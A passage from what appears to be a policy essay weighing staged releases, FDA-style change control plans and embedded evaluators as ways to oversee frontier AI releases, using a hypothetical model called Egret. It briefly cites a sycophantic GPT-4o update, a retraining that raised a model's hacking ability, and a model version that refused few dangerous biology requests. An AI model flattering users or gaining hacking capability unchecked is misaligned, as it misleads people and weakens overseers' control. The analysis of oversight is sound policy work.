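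Each stage can also provide information for the next, but a small preview reveals only common problems. If forty security firms each have 100 conversations a day with Egret for 20 days, they will have had 80,000 in total, enough to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens at least once in about 27,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would probably not appear, but it would happen about ten times a day if the public then had ten million conversations daily. The security firms' conversations also may not show how criminals would use the model.

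Larkfield's plan includes eleven days of public access on its own servers before it releases the weights, but at OpenAI's pace the stages could not be much longer without delaying the next model. A developer could also shorten them under pressure. Unless a regulator or contract enforces the limits, they depend on the company's willingness to keep them, and Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause shows that such commitments may not last.

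Stages can apply inside a company too. Amodei's November outline included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Even 60 days is longer than OpenAI's average gap between releases, so the wait could slow a company that relied on each model to build the next. A fixed wait also applies without proof that the model is dangerous. But it could pass without anyone testing the model, so the law would have to specify what should happen during it.

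### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA regulates some medical devices whose AI software is updated frequently. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, may improve as it learns from more scans, but reviewing every update would be slow. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make certain changes later without seeking approval again.

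The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan can go ahead, but other changes generally need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

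For an AI model, the plan could allow changes that make safety filters block a larger number of dangerous requests. It could also allow retraining if the model's hacking score stays within 10% of the score of the last version an overseer examined and the model still refuses at least 99% of dangerous biological requests. Larkfield's same-day filter for Heron would qualify. The retraining that made Heron much better at hacking would not, and neither would the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests.

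This design keeps pace well because routine repairs don't have to wait in the queue. It is less good at catching unexpected problems. Stroke-detection software does one task, and a hospital can count the strokes it misses, but people use a general-purpose model for millions of things. A plan written in early 2025 would probably have set no limit on flattery, so it would have allowed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. An auditor could still check a sample of changes afterwards to see whether the developer followed the plan.

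The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", and the bill lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can qualify. But the developer would only have to publish a safety report by the time it made the change. It could release the report and the weights together, leaving outsiders no time to read the report first.

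Egret is a new model, so Larkfield could not release it under a plan for Heron. If the company called it an update, the three break-ins would still put it outside the plan and bring it back for review. The regulator would then have to judge the uncertain evidence, as it would under licensing.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

The last design gives outside evaluators access permanently instead of only for a few weeks before a launch. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei's November outline would require this by law and give evaluators what he calls "employee-like access".

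Standing access would help with harm that begins before release, because an evaluator could see internal alerts like the one that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The evaluator would also see which tests the company had skipped, whether it had changed the model since the last test, and what worried its staff. This information would be useful under any of the other designs.

There is little public evidence of what the promises have delivered. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Amodei says that Anthropic has already taken many of the steps in his outline, and that it delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But this doesn't show what evaluators have found, whether they can publish it, or whether they have changed any decision at either company. It is too early to expect much after a few months, though the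 companies could publish the contracts now. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Embedded evaluators may also start to think like the people they work with. They will share offices with developers, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work for them later. Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft for the FAA were in an even weaker position. The evaluators' organization could reduce the risk by rotating its staff every few months, but the new people would know less about the company.

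In the Egret case, an embedded evaluator might notice the break-ins before day 20 and ask Larkfield to start the longer tests at once. If the tests began on day 15 instead, the results would be ready on day 40, one day before the weights were due to be released. If Larkfield refused to wait for them, the evaluator would need the right to tell someone outside the company who could stop the release.
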